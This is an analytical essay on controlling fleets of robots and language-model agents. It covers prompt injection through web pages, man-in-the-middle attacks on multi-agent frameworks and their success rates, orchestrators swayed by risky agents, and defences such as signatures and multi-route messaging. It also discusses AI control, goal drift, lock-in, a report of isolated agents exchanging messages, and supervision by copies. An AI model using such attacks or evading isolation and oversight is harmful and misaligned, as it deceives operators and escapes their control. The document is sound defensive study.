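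The value of a second approver depends on how independent it is of the first. If each of two checks misses one bad order in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in 10,000. If the second check shares the assumption that caused the mistake, as CrowdStrike's validator did, it may add nothing. Two copies of the same AI model would be suspect approvers for the same reason.

CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its sensor code and now lets customers decide when and where to install its detection files. A hospital can wait a day to see whether an update causes problems elsewhere, but its protection against new attacks will also arrive a day late. Cloudflare uses AI tools to check all its code against internal rules, and claims that these rules would have stopped both outages before the code was released. That may be true, but the company wrote the rules with those outages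 in mind, so a better test would be whether they catch a new kind of mistake.

### Removing a compromised unit

A powerful centre can spread a mistake to every unit, so letting the units coordinate among themselves might be safer. Few studies have directly compared the two designs under attack. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) does so using a model of a neighbourhood energy grid.

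Software agents in the model manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households. They exchange messages to agree on a plan that uses as much of the neighbourhood's own energy as possible. From time step 20, one compromised agent sends false power values. From step 36, a controller cuts that agent off. Frost and Nieße compared a central controller, which sends every agent a new communication plan, with decentralised controllers, which stop dealing with the compromised agent and tell their neighbours to do the same. The researchers defined normal performance as the range between the highest and lowest values recorded without an attack.

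| | Central controller | Decentralised controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a plan | Normal throughout | Normal throughout |
| Quality of the plan | Outside the normal range during the attack, normal after the controller acts | Outside the normal range during the attack, normal after the controllers act |
| Number of messages | Normal throughout | Some peaks above the normal range after the controllers act |

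Both designs worked, but the decentralised one needed more messages because the warning had to spread from neighbour to neighbour. In a fleet of 10,000 robots with five neighbours each, a warning could take up to 50,000 messages, compared with 10,000 from dispatch. A city's mobile network could easily handle that, but Frost and Nieße point out that it could matter where bandwidth is limited. They also see an advantage for a central controller after the attack, because it has enough information about the whole system to reassign the excluded agent's work, while a decentralised controller often doesn't.

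The comparison covers only the response to the attack. Frost and Nieße assumed the same detection system in both cases, which combined a central observer with local ones. In their earlier tests, no design reliably detected the false values without reading the messages' contents, and observers that each watched a single agent did best. A central controller might therefore depend on local detectors to identify which agents to exclude, especially where privacy rules keep household data away from the centre.

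The experiment is also a fairly easy test of both designs, because only one agent is compromised and it falsifies only power values. A cleverer compromised agent could accuse an honest neighbour of being compromised, and the decentralised controllers might spread the accusation through the network. An attacker who took over the central controller could exclude any agent. Either attack would bring back the generals' problem of deciding whom to believe, which the experiment doesn't test.

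Units sometimes don't have to identify the attacker. Suppose five robots need to agree on a walking speed. Four honest ones propose 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 metres a second, and a compromised one proposes 9. A simple average gives 2.9. If the robots drop the highest and lowest proposals before averaging, they get 1.4. Whatever the compromised robot proposes, the result stays between 1.3 and 1.4, as long as all the honest robots receive the same figure from it.

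*Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints* (Wang, Mou and Sundaram, 2022) develops filters of this general kind for networks in which the attacker can tell each neighbour something different. The method also handles quantities with several dimensions, such as a position on a map, but it can lose some honest information. In one example, an agent has six positions, including its own, and one of them may be false. The method guarantees that at least two honest positions influence the result, but it may lose the information from the other three.

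### Random faults and strategic attacks

Imani and Lan (2026) argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that people's reason for trusting distributed systems doesn't hold against an intelligent opponent. A team of drones without a central commander can cope with noisy sensors, lost messages and the loss of a few drones because such faults are mostly unrelated and tend to average out, but an attacker can choose faults that add up.

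Seven servers that exchange unsigned messages can tolerate two compromised members. If each server has an independent 1 per cent chance of being faulty at any moment, three or more will be faulty in about one of every 30,000 checks. But if all seven run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it may be able to take over three of them as easily as one.

Imani and Lan are mainly concerned with subtler attacks, in which every unit keeps working. The attacker makes small, plausible changes to what units see or hear, timed for when the team is reassigning tasks or deciding who goes first. For example, one delivery robot might hand over its footbridge reservation to another by message. If an attacker delays the message that cancels the handover, both robots may treat the bridge as reserved for them. Checking each robot individually would find no fault. Units that learn from experience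 can make this worse, because they adapt to the misleading results. Imani and Lan therefore want designers to test whether the whole team stays safe under attack, as well as whether each unit works.

The simulation by Taheri and colleagues, in which an attacker steered three agents by deceiving the other three, gives the argument some support. But Imani and Lan's paper contains no experiment and doesn't compare a distributed team with a centrally controlled one facing the same opponent. Like the operators at Natanz, a central commander would also have to act on reports that an attacker could fake convincingly. It might notice two robots claiming the same bridge sooner than the robots would, since it receives reports from both. But an attacker who got into the centre could assign the bridge to both.

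## Language-model agents under a central orchestrator

The units of a central system can also be programs. Many companies now use one language model to direct others. Each model works as an *agent*, a program in which the model reads text, decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a web search or a file editor. The agent that directs the others, called the *orchestrator*, is the centre, and the others are its units.

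Language-model agents mostly run in data centres with fast links, so delays and lost messages matter less than they do for robots. The orchestrator has more trouble finding out what is actually happening, and agents have more trouble telling genuine orders from other text.

### How an orchestrator works

Suppose a marathon will pass through the city tomorrow, and the delivery company asks an orchestrator which pavement routes to close. The work could go like this:

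1. The orchestrator splits the task into three parts: finding the official road closures, finding out which streets were crowded last year, and listing tomorrow's urgent parcels.
2. It writes an instruction for each part and sends it to a separate agent.
3. Each agent works alone, perhaps for dozens of steps. One opens web pages, another searches old robot reports, and the third reads the bookings.
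4. Each agent sends back a short summary.
5. The orchestrator compares the summaries, asks for more work if they conflict, and chooses the routes to close.

An ordinary program called the *harness* passes the messages along and runs the tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists what the designer must decide: how the orchestrator combines the agents' answers, whether it can overrule an agent, whether anything carries over from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

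### Orders and data in the same text

A conventional controller receives orders and measurements through separate inputs. A robot's motor controller, for example, might take a target speed from one input and wheel readings from another, so even a false wheel reading can't become an order.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the orchestrator's instruction and the contents of a web page as one long sequence of text, and it has to work out which parts to follow. If the marathon's website contains a sentence addressed to AI agents, the agent reading the page may obey it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The agent may also copy the sentence into its summary, so that the orchestrator receives it in a message from one of its own agents.

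He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *To trust or not to trust* that language models treat every input as part of the context without checking whether it is reliable. This is slightly overstated, because developers mark where text comes from and train models to give some sources priority. But training only makes a model less likely to follow a stray instruction, while a separate input for instructions makes following one impossible.

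A signature can prove that the summary came from the web agent, but it can't show which of its sentences began as instructions from someone else.

### What the summaries leave out

The web agent may read fifty pages and return 200 words. If it misjudges what matters and leaves out that the footbridge closes an hour before the race, the orchestrator can't recover that fact through more reasoning.

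Kim and colleagues describe the loss of information between agents as a drawback of dividing the work. A single agent keeps its steps in one memory, while agents in a group have to compress what they know into messages. A single agent can also lose information, because its software drops part of the history when the history grows too long.

The harness also affects what the orchestrator sees. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators on tasks in which one of four agents had a risky goal. Under one harness, OpenCode, the orchestrator could see a safer answer in 65.6 per cent of tasks. Under another, OpenClaw, it could see one in only 20 per cent, even when the harness had launched every agent the orchestrator requested. The harnesses ran different sets of models, which probably explains part of the gap. Within OpenClaw, the figure ranged from 7 to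 61 per cent depending on the model.

### Catching errors at the centre

An orchestrator that sees all the answers can catch some errors before they reach the result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) has a simple model of this. Suppose *n* agents each handle a separate part of a task and each makes an error with probability *p*. One surviving error spoils the result. Without any checks, the result fails with probability

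1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, this falls to

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If ten agents each err 5 per cent of the time, the unchecked result fails 40 per cent of the time. An orchestrator that catches four errors in five reduces that to just under 10 per cent.

The model assumes that errors are independent and that the orchestrator catches a constant share of them. Neither assumption is safe when the agents and the orchestrator run on the same language model, because they may make the same mistakes.

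Kim and colleagues measured the effect of central coordination in 260 combinations of task, model and design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each design the same tools and the same average amount of text to reason with. In the independent design, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the central design, an orchestrator divided the task and checked the answers over several rounds.

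The table gives the average percentage of tasks each design solved. For the first three tasks, the figures for independent agents are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents under an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
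| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Central coordination helped most with financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

The orchestrated system did badly in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent working alone looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The orchestrator split these steps among three agents, giving the recipe to one, the inventory to another and the crafting to the third, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages this required used up some of the limited text that the agents needed for planning.

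Averaged over the six tasks, the orchestrated groups solved 44 per cent, the independent groups 38 per cent and a single agent about 45 per cent. So an orchestrator is usually better than no coordination, but splitting the work among several agents is often a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and only 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced, rather than how often the agents failed. A single agent failed more than half the tasks, so no group could have failed even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the error-growth measure had no significant effect on performance by itself once they accounted for other features of the designs.

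Independent agents left out facts they needed in 24.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for agents under an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 per cent. So although summaries can lose information, an orchestrator that compares several of them can also detect omissions.

Agents can check one another without an orchestrator. In a fourth design, they did this by debating. They left out facts in 11.2 per cent of cases. They solved slightly more web and office tasks than the orchestrated groups, but slightly fewer financial tasks. The independent design was also easy to beat, because nothing in it compared the agents' answers. Even a simple majority vote might have narrowed the gap.

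The best-supported finding is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can do more alone, so an orchestrator may now add less on these six tasks, though it could still help with harder ones.

Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller test on web research, in which they mixed strong and weak models. For all three companies' models, groups with strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than groups with weak workers under a strong one.

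### When somebody changes the messages

In these experiments, every message arrived unaltered. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker reads and replaces the messages sent to one agent. The attacker knew the task but controlled none of the agents and didn't know how they were connected.

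The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered multiple-choice questions or wrote short programs. In some runs the attacker tried to make the group give a particular wrong answer or add an unwanted function to its program, and in others to make it refuse the task. The table shows the percentage of attacks that worked in AutoGen, a popular framework.

| How the agents were connected | Wrong answer in biology | Unwanted code | Refusal in biology |
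|---|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 93.1 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| In a tree, with two agents reporting to each parent | 40.7 | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Everyone to everyone | 43.9 | 96.3 | 94.9 |

In a chain, each agent relies on the one before it, and no other agent can object. When agents discussed the question, they noticed wrong answers more often. They seldom objected to the extra function, probably because the rest of the program still worked.

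The tree structure is the closest to an orchestrator with agents below it. When the attacker changed the messages to a parent instead of a lower agent, the attacker's success rate in causing wrong answers rose from 40.7 to 67.4 per cent. Higher positions have more influence on the result, so links near the centre need the most protection. Some figures differ between the paper's tables, so small differences between structures mean little.

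The same attack had very different results on two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, it succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time whichever role the attacker chose. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or chief product officer, but it succeeded 45 to 69 per cent of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer. He et al. attribute ChatDev's greater resistance to the fixed goal and output it sets for each phase. It must also have helped that ChatDev's chief executive and chief product officer don't help write the code. But that can't be the whole explanation, because MetaGPT's product manager doesn't write code either, and attacks through that role succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time.

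Unless the attacker had stolen a key, signatures would have stopped these replacements, though they can't prevent blocking. He and colleagues didn't test them.

In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied changes spread over several rounds of conversation. Their agents ran on the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The attack succeeded in 71.8 to 95.3 per cent of cases, depending on the task and on whether the agents formed a flat group, a chain or a hierarchy. In the hierarchy it succeeded in 77.3 to 95.3 per cent of cases, so that structure gave no special protection. However, the attacker chose its own goal for each task and could presumably pick an easy one.

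A second language model inspected the messages for signs of tampering. These changes scored 67.5 to 82.6 on a scale where higher means harder to detect, compared with 12.1 to 48.5 for the attack by He, Lin and colleagues. An inspector that judges messages by their wording will miss changes that look natural. A signature check doesn't depend on wording, so signing would have helped even more here than in the first experiment.

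### Scoring how trustworthy a message looks

Signatures can't help when a genuine agent sends a bad message. He, Dai and colleagues' system therefore examines the *attention* patterns that each message produces in a separate language model, which show how much weight the model gives each piece of its input. The system uses these patterns to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any of the six scores passes a limit, the system filters the message out.

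Without a defence, the refusal version of the man-in-the-middle attack succeeded in 73.5 to 94.6 per cent of cases, depending on the task and structure. The filter reduced that to between 14.1 and 24.8 per cent.

The system can also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent that has had more than 80 per cent of its recent messages flagged. This cut the attack's success rate to between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent. But every agent in this attack is honest, so the system presumably removed one that merely had a bad link. An attacker could exploit this to get a particular agent removed.

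The filter also flagged 6.7 to 9.6 per cent of messages when there was no attack. If 10 messages in 1,000 are false, and the filter catches 85 per cent of them but also flags 8 per cent of the rest, it flags about 88 messages, of which only 8 or 9 are false. The loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks was under 2 per cent, according to He and colleagues, but their own results include a rise in errors from 28.7 to 32.8 per cent on one set of programming tasks.

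Signatures would have been the better defence against messages altered in transit, because a signature check would not reject unaltered ones. The scores are more useful when an agent is itself compromised, because that agent would sign its own errors and they would pass the check. In one such test, on physics questions, the attack raised the error rate of a chain of agents from 41.7 to 69.3 per cent, and the filter reduced it to 51.4 per cent.

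### Sending the message by several routes

Companies may find signatures awkward to use between agents from different organisations. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRROR* that such agents often communicate through a third party's gateway, which has to decrypt each message to pass it on. The gateway can therefore change the text even if the link to it is encrypted. The researchers acknowledge that signatures from sender to receiver would solve this, but consider the keys a burden to issue, store and replace, especially in agent software that tends to leak what it holds.

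Their alternative is to send the same message by several routes. With five routes, it works like this:

1. The sender writes the message once and computes its fingerprint.
2. Three routes carry the message with the fingerprint, and two carry the fingerprint alone.
3. The receiver accepts the message only if at least three of the five routes deliver the same fingerprint.
4. It then takes the text from any route that matches.

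An attacker who controls two of the five routes can change both the text and the fingerprint sent along them, but the other three still agree. This scheme tolerates a larger share of bad members than the Byzantine generals could, because the sender is honest and messages can only be corrupted in transit.

Lun and colleagues tested the scheme with the same kind of attack on AutoGen, MetaGPT and a third framework, Camel. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half the routes. In the AutoGen programming test, every attack succeeded once the attacker controlled more than half. They acknowledge that these results follow from the design, so the tests mainly show that their program works as intended. The scheme needs no extra text from a language model, whereas having a model judge every message used 35 times as much text in one test and blocked up to 44.2 per cent of harmless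 messages in another.

The guarantee depends on the routes failing independently. If an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of controlling each of five routes, the chance that the attacker controls three or more is about one in 100,000. If all five run through the same provider, that chance rises to 1 per cent, and adding more routes through that provider doesn't reduce it. Five routes split two, two and one among three providers can survive the loss of any one provider, unless two of the providers secretly rent the same equipment.

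The experiment didn't test this assumption, because all the routes shared one backend. Lun and colleagues leave open whether nominally separate providers are independent. They also didn't compare their method with signatures, which would have protected the text without independent routes. The risk that a language model leaks the signing key seems manageable if an ordinary program does the signing and the model never sees the key.

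Sending a message by several routes still has an advantage over signing it when the attacker blocks messages. A company could sign the message and also send it by two or three routes, so that one honest route would be enough instead of a majority. Neither method protects against a compromised sender.

### Choosing an agent by its name

An orchestrator must also decide which agents to use and whose answer to act on. It usually sees each agent's name and perhaps the model behind it. Mao and colleagues examined how much these labels matter. In each of their 1,890 tasks, one agent had a risky goal, while the other three worked for the user. The researchers sometimes mislabeled an agent, for example by presenting another company's model as one from the orchestrator's own family. They ran eight orchestrators under three harnesses, which gave 27,826 valid runs.

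The orchestrator obtained the risky agent's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6 per cent when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which the risky answer determined the outcome rose much less, from 18.1 to 25.3 per cent. In the examples Mao and colleagues give, the set of models behind the agents changed along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

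Orchestrators often received good advice but did not follow it. When all four agents replied and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84 per cent of tasks but prevailed in only 25 per cent. Even when another agent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72 per cent of cases on average. This average covers fairly few runs, because contradictions were rare. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which the risky agent kept its influence after a contradiction. A language model scored the runs, although it agreed reasonably well with experts on a sample of 96.

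Signed certificates could expose an agent that pretends to be a different model. To see whether that would make the group safer, Mao and colleagues tried three changes with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. The table gives the harm scores at the end of the task, where higher is worse.

| Harness | Names shown | Names hidden | Names proved genuine | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
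| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving that the agents' names were genuine raised the harm score in all three harnesses, though only negligibly in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think a proven name made the risky agent more credible. That fits the limits of a certificate, which can show that an agent is a well-known model but not that its advice is good. The result is only suggestive, however, because the test used a single orchestrator.

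Hiding the names improved 20 of the 24 scores, including how often the orchestrator missed a risk, but it slightly increased the final harm in two harnesses. A company that hides names also loses information about which models are better at a job.

### Logs, permissions and checks outside the model

Orchestrated agents are in several ways easier to control than robots, though all this may make them seem harder. The company can record every message and tool call. Unlike with a robot on a tram crossing, it can also stop an agent between two steps, rerun it from the same point, or test it a thousand times on a copy of the company's files.

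A full log makes up for some of what the summaries lose. The orchestrator may see only 200 words, but an ordinary program can search all fifty pages for tomorrow's date and report any closure that the summary omitted. The log also helps people trace an error to the agent that introduced it, although by then the harm may be permanent. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, the harm remained in 96.1 per cent of cases once an agent had completed a dangerous action.

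Narrow permissions work earlier. The agent that reads the marathon's website doesn't need permission to change the robots' map. Without that permission, if a sentence on the site misleads the agent, the worst it can do directly is send a false summary. The company can also set the harness to accept only a list of street names and times. The list might still contain a wrong street, but it has little room for an instruction. This partly restores the separate inputs of a conventional controller, but the format also excludes useful remarks, such as a warning that the organisers may change the route overnight.

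The strongest checks run outside any language model. For example, the orchestrator could send its proposed closures to an ordinary program that applies up to twenty and refers any more to a person for approval. No wording in a message can raise that limit. The program can also save the old map first, so that dispatch can undo a mistake in seconds. Like the robots' refusal rules, it will miss a wrong closure that looks normal, and if it refers too many closures to a person, the requests will pile up as they did for Waymo.

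Checks have to come before the action. Mao and colleagues examined tasks in which all four agents had replied and one contradicted the risky answer. The risk still spread in 13.4 per cent of these tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5 per cent when it did so later. But an instruction to check first didn't reliably reduce harm, as the last column of the table shows, and under OpenCode it raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. Under OpenClaw, the orchestrator often had no safer answer to compare, which limited what an extra check could do.

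The company also has to test whether its restrictions hold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages. The map program's limit of twenty closures is easier to test than a language model's judgement, because an engineer can try to apply a twenty-first and see whether the program blocks it.

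## Whether shared goals can replace orders

Most of the problems described so far arise because a centre has to tell its units what to do. If every robot shared the company's goals, orders would matter much less. A robot would clear the tram line without waiting for dispatch, and it would have no reason to exaggerate how long a trip takes. Jamming the link would achieve less, because the robot would keep acting sensibly on its own.

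However, a shared goal does not supply missing information. The two robots in Witsenhausen's trolley problem have the same goal but still have trouble achieving it because each has measured something different.

Identical software does not guarantee a shared goal. If 10,000 robots each have the goal "keep my battery charged", they will compete for the same chargers. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes this point about digital copies of a human brain, which could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness.

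It also matters which goal the units share. One robot's goal might be to deliver parcels safely, and another's to do whatever dispatch intends. The first can work for months without a message, but if the company decides to stop deliveries near a school, its goal will still favor making them. The second will accept the change, but it has to be told, so it still depends on the link. Neither robot gives the company everything that full control with perfect communication would.

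Both designs also rely on avoiding *goal drift*, a change over time in what a system aims at. If 10,000 copies start with the same goal but each learns from different streets, their goals may diverge.

### The argument from distance

The argument against lasting unity is easiest to see in the extreme case of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that has spread to many star systems. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

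| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signals travel at a finite speed | Physics |
| 2 | Distant parts must act before the centre can answer | The delay is physics, but whether a part can wait depends on its situation |
| 3 | Parts that act alone may develop aims of their own | Conjecture |
| 4 | So no part has total control of the whole | Conclusion |

The nearest star after the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a part of the AI there would wait at least 8.4 years for an answer from Earth. Across the Milky Way, the wait would be roughly 200,000 years. The expansion of the universe is also accelerating, and some regions are already so far apart that a signal sent now from one will never reach the other.

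Whether a part has to act in the meantime depends on the task. It could wait 8.4 years to build a telescope, but not to dodge an asteroid.

If even one of a part's decisions cannot wait for the centre, the centre lacks full control of that part. This is a modest result, because the part may still do exactly what the centre would have ordered. The third premise is needed only to conclude from this that the system lacks unity, and no law of physics supports that premise.

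Distance alone can't produce separate aims. Its effect depends on the signal delay relative to how fast the parts compute, and by that measure ordinary computers are already far apart. A processor running at a billion steps a second completes about 100 million steps while a signal travels between servers on opposite sides of the Earth, yet this delay doesn't cause the servers to develop different aims. The third premise therefore requires parts that can change their aims by learning.

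Copies of a program can also agree without exchanging signals. The same program gives the same output for the same input, so a distant part could run a copy of the centre's decision program to work out what the centre would decide. But the two copies will have received different inputs, so their outputs may differ. If the centre's program keeps learning, the distant copy also goes out of date. The centre and the distant part could exchange updated copies every few decades if they were close enough. Otherwise they would have to freeze the program, which would prevent either from improving it.

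Another possible reason to expect separate aims is that a very large mind might work better as many smaller ones with limited contact, like cells separated by membranes. If so, competition would favour minds built that way. This is conjecture too, and limited contact doesn't have to mean conflict. The cells of a body mostly cooperate for decades, although cancer shows that they can stop.

### Parts that agree and still conflict

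An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that a single dominant AI would break up even if great distances didn't separate its parts. Any large system needs specialised parts, and their practical interests conflict even if the parts share ultimate values. Military branches, intelligence agencies and powerful cities compete in this way within one country. A system that had already taken over the world would also have no outside enemy to hold it together.

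The human examples are weaker evidence than they look because an intelligence agency employs people who want promotions and budgets for their own sake, whereas a company can build robots that don't. But training programs for specialised tasks can create a similar conflict. If the company rewards its routing program for speed and its safety program for avoiding collisions, the two will work against each other even though the company wants both speed and safety. The company can reduce this conflict by scoring the programs together, if it notices the problem.

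The essay's second argument is that success changes the world until the original goal no longer has a clear meaning. Its example is liberty, which Americans understood more clearly in the 18th century than they do now. The essay also cites theorems by Gödel and Löb about the limits of formal systems that reason about themselves, and failed attempts to design an AI with provably stable goals. It fairly calls the theorems only "suggestive". Two decades of failure show that the problem is hard but not that it is unsolvable.

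### The case for lasting unity

Finnveden and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by which they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Their argument has four premises:

1. An institution could store a detailed goal indefinitely without losing any of it.
2. Its builders could make AI systems that pursue this goal.
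3. The institution could prevent those systems from drifting, or catch the ones that do.
4. If it held uncontested military and economic power, it could stop outsiders from disrupting it.

Such an institution could then pursue its goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they warn that making a badly chosen goal permanent could be a catastrophe.

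The first premise covers storing an AI as well as a text. A written constitution can't answer a question its authors never considered, but an AI that had discussed the goal at length with the founders could. The institution could store that AI and restart it whenever a new question came up.

The second premise assumes somebody has solved a version of the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think an easy version would be enough. The systems wouldn't have to be more capable than humans, and their goals could differ slightly from the founders'. They could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. This last point depends on the fourth premise, so the argument applies less well to a company with competitors.

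No government has lasted anything like a million years, which seems to count against the idea. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of collapse, such as invasion, the death of leaders and revolt by supporters, need not affect an institution that runs on loyal AI and has no rivals. Their reply weakens the historical evidence but gives no evidence that such an institution would be stable. They consider the first and fourth premises solid but are less certain of the other two, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

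### More copies and shared flaws

The simplest protection against random errors is to keep several copies and follow the majority. Suppose three copies of a program each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

Suppose the copies also share a flaw that makes them all wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

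| Copies | Independent errors only | With the shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

The shared flaw keeps the rate of wrong majorities at 0.1 per cent or higher, however many copies are added. Without the flaw, each extra pair of copies would make a wrong majority at least 25 times rarer.

Redundancy against random hardware faults also takes little extra hardware per operation as calculations get longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite a result, dating back to John von Neumann in 1952, that the hardware needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations when the overall chance of error is held constant. A calculation with a trillion operations therefore needs only about twice as much hardware per operation as one with a million.

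Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that using redundant copies to correct errors works only if the errors are independent, which is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disruptions. The assumption is even weaker for errors of judgement, because exact copies of a mind share all the original's flaws, and copying does not protect against those. They suggest giving the copies slightly different backgrounds and showing them the same evidence in different orders. This would make some of their mistakes independent, but not those that come from their shared design.

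Voting also works only when there are few options. If a thousand copies each design a bridge, they will produce a thousand different designs. Instead, one or a few copies would have to propose designs, and the majority could then reject any that looked unsafe.

### Correct processing can change a goal

Error correction protects a goal against damage but, as Finnveden and colleagues concede, not against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". A system that learns may end up with a different goal even if every bit stays intact and every calculation is right.

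Suppose the robots share the goal "keep out of pedestrians' way" and learn what counts as a pedestrian from thousands of encounters. Then electric scooters become common on the pavement, and some robots start to treat their riders as pedestrians while others treat them as vehicles. No robot has made a computing error, but the goal now means different things to different robots. Comparing their stored copies of the goal would not reveal this, because the wording hasn't changed.

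Drift like this might not happen if designers could keep an AI's goals separate from everything else it learns. Finnveden and colleagues think this may be possible, but humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGI does the same, new experience could occasionally change its goals.

### Resets and supervision by less-changed copies

An institution could still limit the damage by resetting its systems to a tested state. Suppose each robot has a 0.01 per cent chance of drifting each day. Without resets, about 950 of the 10,000 robots would have drifted after 1,000 days. If dispatch restored the tested software every night, about one robot would still drift each day, but it would be back to normal the next morning.

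A reset also deletes what the robot has learned, such as how to compensate for a worn wheel. It helps only if the drift is random. If something on the street causes the drift, such as the scooters, the robot will encounter it again the next day. Each nightly reset also restores any flaw in the tested state.

For work that needs long experience, Finnveden and colleagues propose having copies that have changed less supervise it. A research AI might study a problem for years, but copies that had spent much less time on the problem would have to approve each of its designs. These copies might not understand every decision, but they could block the dangerous ones.

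The supervisors would need to distinguish drift from learning, since a well-informed system should sometimes disagree with an ignorant one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several warning signs: the system may clearly contradict the original goal, a less-informed copy may read a fair summary of its reasoning and conclude that the system has broken a rule nobody wanted broken, or copies that receive the same facts in a different order may reach different conclusions. But they note that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. The supervisors would have to object often enough to catch real drift without stopping useful learning.

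Testing has a similar gap. Suppose a system behaves badly only when it sees the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. The testers can't find the factors, so they can't produce the input, but the system can recognise it by multiplying the two numbers it is given. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the system more closely whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and giving the supervisors tools to inspect its internal computations. They expect such tools to become good enough eventually, but are significantly uncertain.

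They also suggest interpreting the goal centrally. Each robot would aim to follow dispatch's interpretation of "pedestrian" rather than its own, and would ask if it was unsure. This would prevent the disagreement about scooters but create a single point of failure. Several interpreters could reduce that risk by agreeing on each ruling before publishing it.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that central interpretation is limited by the speed of light. A colony ten light-years away would work from rulings at least ten years old and wait twenty years for an answer. The lock-in argument is therefore consistent with the first two steps of the argument from distance. It conflicts with the third, because Finnveden and colleagues claim that tests, resets and local supervisors could keep the colony loyal between messages. Neither side has experiments to support its claim about such systems.

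If all this failed, the institution could refuse to let its systems consider troublesome ideas, or halt technological and social change. That would remove most causes of drift, but it might also leave the institution unable to escape when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Many of these measures would raise serious ethical problems if the AI systems had interests of their own, a possibility that Finnveden and colleagues leave open.

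### Yampolskiy's case against full control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He bases this claim on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a program that plays noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He leaves systems between these two, such as parcel fleets and today's language-model agents, to future work.

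His proof against literal obedience is a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" disobeys it by obeying and obeys it by disobeying. This shows that no machine can comply with every sentence phrased as an order. But "Disobey!" doesn't specify a behaviour, so the paradox doesn't show that there is any behaviour the machine can't be made to perform, and it doesn't rule out full control as defined here. A robot could reply that the order is invalid, and dispatch could still make it go anywhere it is able to go.

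At the other end of Yampolskiy's scale, people by definition have no control over an AI that acts on its own judgement of what is good for them. He sees every system between these extremes as trading safety against control. He accepts that a system in the middle could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk, but it would still fall short of his standard.

The rest of his case borrows impossibility results from other fields. Ashby, for example, showed that a regulator can never be perfect if it detects disturbances only through its own errors. A robot that steers by its distance from the middle of the pavement can't detect a sideways slope until it has started to slide, so it can't prevent the slide entirely. The result still allows an error of only 2 millimetres, and it doesn't apply to a robot whose camera can detect the slope ahead.

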